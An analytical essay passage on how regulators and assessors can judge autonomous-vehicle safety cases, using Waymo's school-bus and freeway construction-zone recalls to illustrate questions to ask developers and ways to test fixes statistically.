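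The road standards are less demanding about explanation than EASA's aviation paper, treating it as possible support for the argument. EASA distinguishes explanations for engineers and accident investigators from those a pilot needs during a flight, and sets objectives for both. It also accepts that a network may not be fully explainable, in which case the applicant has to reduce the remaining risk in other ways, such as with a monitor or a conventional backup. All of these documents would still require a developer with a good attribution map to test the system.

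### California's rule

California made a safety case a legal requirement for driverless services in 2026. An applicant for a deployment permit must give the California DMV a "comprehensive description" of its safety case, including the evidence for functional safety (faults), safety of the intended function, AI safety, cybersecurity and operational safety. Each area must follow "relevant standards and best practices", though the clause doesn't specify which ones. The DMV may bring in outside experts to review the submission.

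The applicant must also have driven at least 50,000 test miles across its intended operational design domain. At the earlier guess of one working emergency scene per 50,000 miles, the test cars would meet about one. Nearly all the evidence about emergency scenes must therefore come from other parts of the safety case. A company that later wants to change its permit's operating terms needs an updated safety case and another 25,000 test miles, in which the cars might not meet a fire.

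Applicants for fully driverless permits must also report the past year's collisions, certain braking events and every time a car became immobilised. The immobilisation reports are useful because a stationary car can block an ambulance without appearing in a crash record.

One weakness is that the applicant has to submit only descriptions of the safety case and the evidence, so an official could read a persuasive summary without seeing any failed tests. The department can ask for more, but much then depends on whether its staff know what to ask for.

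### Questions for the developer

A good model is NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about its cars passing stopped school buses. The agency asked how many stopped school buses each car had encountered, which software version each car was running during an incident, and what measures and criteria Waymo had used in its tests. For each incident, it requested video next to a rendering of the car's planned path and the paths it had predicted for others. If these didn't fully explain the car's behaviour, Waymo was to add views of the perception system's output. With this material, an investigator could often tell whether the car had failed to detect the bus or had misjudged it.

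The same approach works for emergency scenes.

| Question | An answer that should worry the assessor |
|---|---|
| How many blocked lanes has this software version met, and at how many did it fail? | A mileage total for all versions |
| Who chose the test scenes, and had the engineers seen them? | The team that built the software also chose the tests |
| What is the result for the worst kind of scene? | An overall average |
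| What did the perception system report in each failure? | A one-line cause, with no record of the output |
| What test result would have stopped the release? | Nobody had set one beforehand |
| Which claim in the safety case did the latest incident disprove? | None, because the incident was unusual |
| What happens when a remote worker gives a wrong answer? | The workers receive thorough training |
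| What else changed in the release that contained the fix? | "Other enhancements" |

An explanation that calls the scene "unusual" deserves particular suspicion. Any scene is unusual if described in enough detail, so the word explains nothing unless the developer can say how often such scenes occur and which other scenes share the problem.

### Did the school-bus fix work?

Waymo's recalls are a rare chance to ask these questions about real repairs. In the school-bus recall of December 2025, the software had prioritized getting out of a bus's way over staying stopped for it. The first case Waymo knows of came on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. On 30 October an internal committee decided to release a fix before the next regular update. Waymo installed it on all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

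In its filing with NHTSA, Waymo wrote only that this followed "successful validation". It did not give the number of test scenes or a pass mark. The first installations came six days after the committee's decision, although engineers had begun work on the fix before the decision.

The Austin school district counted five more violations in November after Waymo gave an assurance on the 5th, according to TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. These don't necessarily mean that the fix failed, because some cars didn't have it until the 17th. The software version in each car at the time would show whether it did. Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, noted in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, that the district had by then documented 19 incidents, and asked Waymo whether it had a fix and would file a recall.

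Waymo announced the recall on 5 December. Shepardson (2025) reported in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* that the company believed the November updates had "meaningfully improved" performance. Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that Waymo had declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. Waymo also told NHTSA that the sensors and software for avoiding people had kept working while its cars passed the buses.

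On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin passed another school bus, this time for a different reason. According to a preliminary account from the federal accident investigators, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the car drove on. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so a human driver might have done no better.

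Changing how the software ranks its duties can't prevent this, because the car had stayed stopped until a person gave it false information. Testers who checked only the software would have passed it, because the fault lay in the combination of car, question and worker.

*US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened a review of the fix in November 2026 because most of the incidents came after the update, and that the review covers 2,895 cars. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026), which adds that the public can't see the total number of incidents.

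The fact that most incidents came after the fix is weak evidence against it without the number of times the cars encountered school buses. Suppose Waymo's cars had passed buses illegally ten times a month for the two months before the fix, and the fix prevented three quarters of such cases. At 2.5 a month, the roughly nine school months since then would have produced about 22 incidents, compared with 20 before. A growing fleet would have added more. The lack of citations since March is also weak evidence that the fix worked, because a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited, and schools close for the summer.

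An assessor who knew the number of encounters could judge both whether the fix helped and whether it was good enough. Suppose the cars failed 20 times in 10,000 encounters with stopped buses before the fix and five times in 10,000 afterwards. If the fix had no effect, five or fewer of the 25 failures would come after it only about once in 500 times, so it almost certainly helped. But five failures in 10,000 encounters put the 95% upper limit on the new failure rate at about 1 in 950, just above a target of 1 in 1,000. Waymo's statement that performance had "meaningfully improved" could therefore be true even if the fix wasn't good enough.

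### The freeway fix and the ban

The freeway case began with six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given the cars better information about closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles.

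The stated cause was that the cars had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June, according to its filing with NHTSA. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority, slowed the car when it might be in one, and improved its response to emergency vehicles there. Outside the software, Waymo improved its handling of planned closures and made more remote help available.

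That is a sensible list if the aim is to reduce risk quickly, but it makes the cause harder to establish because a drop in incidents could come from any item on it. If the better information about planned closures caused most of the drop, for example, the cars would be just as likely as before to enter a lane that police had closed five minutes earlier.

The problem returned in the autumn, when Waymo's cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers' account of the latest recall papers. The Associated Press article *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) instead dates the entry of three cars into a closure on US Route 101 to 5 November. In a separate incident, a Waymo car briefly used the shoulder to try to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock.

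California restricted Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". A spokesperson pointed out that the new incidents came after corrective action for those of 18 May (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), but continued testing with trained specialists (EconoTimes, 2026, *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction*).

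Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. One concerns officers directing traffic, and Waymo had already finished the update for it. The other concerns closed freeway lanes. Claims Journal reported that Waymo attributed that problem to unusual circumstances and was still working on the remedy.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, and its crash record on city streets is much better than that of human drivers. But 11 incidents without a collision are only enough to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one in four such incidents would end in a collision. The evidence is weaker still because three of the incidents happened on the same day, perhaps at the same closure.

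The problem's return doesn't prove that the June software had no effect. Even if the cars had gone without an incident from 25 June to 1 October, about 14 weeks, they would have had only an even chance of going another 14 without one, according to Littlewood and Strigini's formula. The June fix may also have worked for the arrangement of cones on 18 May but not for others. A "closed lane" can be a ramp with a sign, a row of cones with a gap, or a police car parked at an angle, and a network may respond differently to each.

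Keeping the cars off freeways is the only remedy whose effect anyone can check immediately, because a car that never enters a freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane. Waymo's interim remedy for flooded roads in the spring worked similarly. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) acknowledged the interim remedy but required Waymo to file an amended report describing the final one.

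### What the records show about perception

The perception system's output has not been published for any of these cases, and outsiders can learn much more about it in some cases than in others.

| Incidents | What the records show | What they leave undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | The cars detected the buses, since they were stopping for them | How reliably the cars recognise flashing lights and stop arms |
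| School bus, 12 January 2026 | The car stopped and asked about the signals | Whether its own network had detected them, and what the worker could see |
| Ramp closures, April 2026 | The cars "did not recognize" the signs | Whether the detector missed the signs or misread them |
| Cones, 18 May 2026 | Wrong priorities, failed recognition, or both | Which of these applied to each of the seven cars |
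| Closed lanes, October and November 2026 | The cars entered closed lanes and kept driving | Whether the cause was the same as in May |

Waymo could resolve the "and/or" by replaying the seven drives of 18 May with the closure added to the perception system's output, as in the fire engine test described earlier. It may well have done this. But without seeing the results, a regulator can't tell whether the next fix should be a better detector or a different order of priorities, or judge whether Waymo has fixed the right problem.

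### Testing the next fix

California will lift its restriction when Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo should replay the incidents with the new software and show that the cars stay out of the closed lanes. That would prove little, however, because the engineers designed the fix around those incidents, and the software would probably pass even if it still failed at other lane closures.

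A better test uses scenes of the same kind that the engineers have never seen. An independent team could gather them from the road authorities' records of lane closures, which list closures whether or not a car detected them. Matching those records to the fleet's routes would also show how many closures the cars had passed correctly, a number missing from every account of these recalls. The team would then give some of the closures to the engineers and keep the rest for the test. It has to divide the data by closure, not by car or frame. If four of the seven drives past the same closure on 18 May went to the engineers and three into the test, the test would mostly measure how well the system remembered that closure.

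Testers should run the old software on the test scenes first. If it passes, the scenes don't reproduce the failure, and a pass by the new software doesn't show that the failure is fixed. This check matters most in simulation, where the cones may be easier to detect than they are on a wet road at night.

By the zero-failure formula, 300 new closures without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the cars fail at no more than 1 in 100. The held-back scenes lose their value with use, though. Suppose an inadequate fix has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the engineers submit five such fixes in turn. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

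$$1-0.95^5\approx 23\%$$

and it rises further if the engineers learn from each failure which scenes are in the test. The team therefore needs fresh scenes for each serious attempt, or a strict limit on the number of attempts.

The next question is whether the fix made anything else worse. The school-bus fault itself came from an update to another part of the software. An ordinary regression test, which reruns old scenes on new software, might have missed it because the cars stopped for the buses at first. A car would have passed any test scene that ended once it was stationary. To catch the fault, the scene has to run until the bus pulls in its stop arm.

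A drop in total failures can hide new ones. Suppose the old software fails in 30 of 10,000 test scenes and the new software fails in 20. The new version may have fixed 25 of the old failures and introduced 15 others. If ten of those 15 involve an ambulance approaching from behind, the developer has replaced one emergency-scene problem with another. An assessor should ask for a list of the scenes that the old software handled and the new software doesn't.

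Each fix also suggests where to look for side effects. A car that stays stopped more firmly for a school bus may fail to make room for an ambulance. A car that prioritizes construction zones may respond too late to other hazards, such as a vehicle cutting in. And a car that slows whenever it might be in a construction zone will sometimes slow for no reason on a fast road with traffic close behind.

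When a release contains several changes, the developer can rerun the held-back scenes with each change switched off in turn. If the cars pass without the new detector but fail without the closure information, the detector can't yet handle these scenes on its own, and the cars could still fail at closures that nobody has announced.

The test should also include the remote workers. A developer could mix recorded scenes with known answers into the live requests and count how often a worker's answer would send the car past a stopped bus or into a fire scene. Because the workers wouldn't know which requests were tests, the measured error rate should be close to the real one.

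In the last stage, on the road, trained specialists can supervise the new software on freeways before the developer releases it to a small part of the fleet. Before that release, the developer should write down how many incidents would lead it to withdraw the software. Otherwise, the people who approved the release will have to decide after each incident whether it was just an anomaly.
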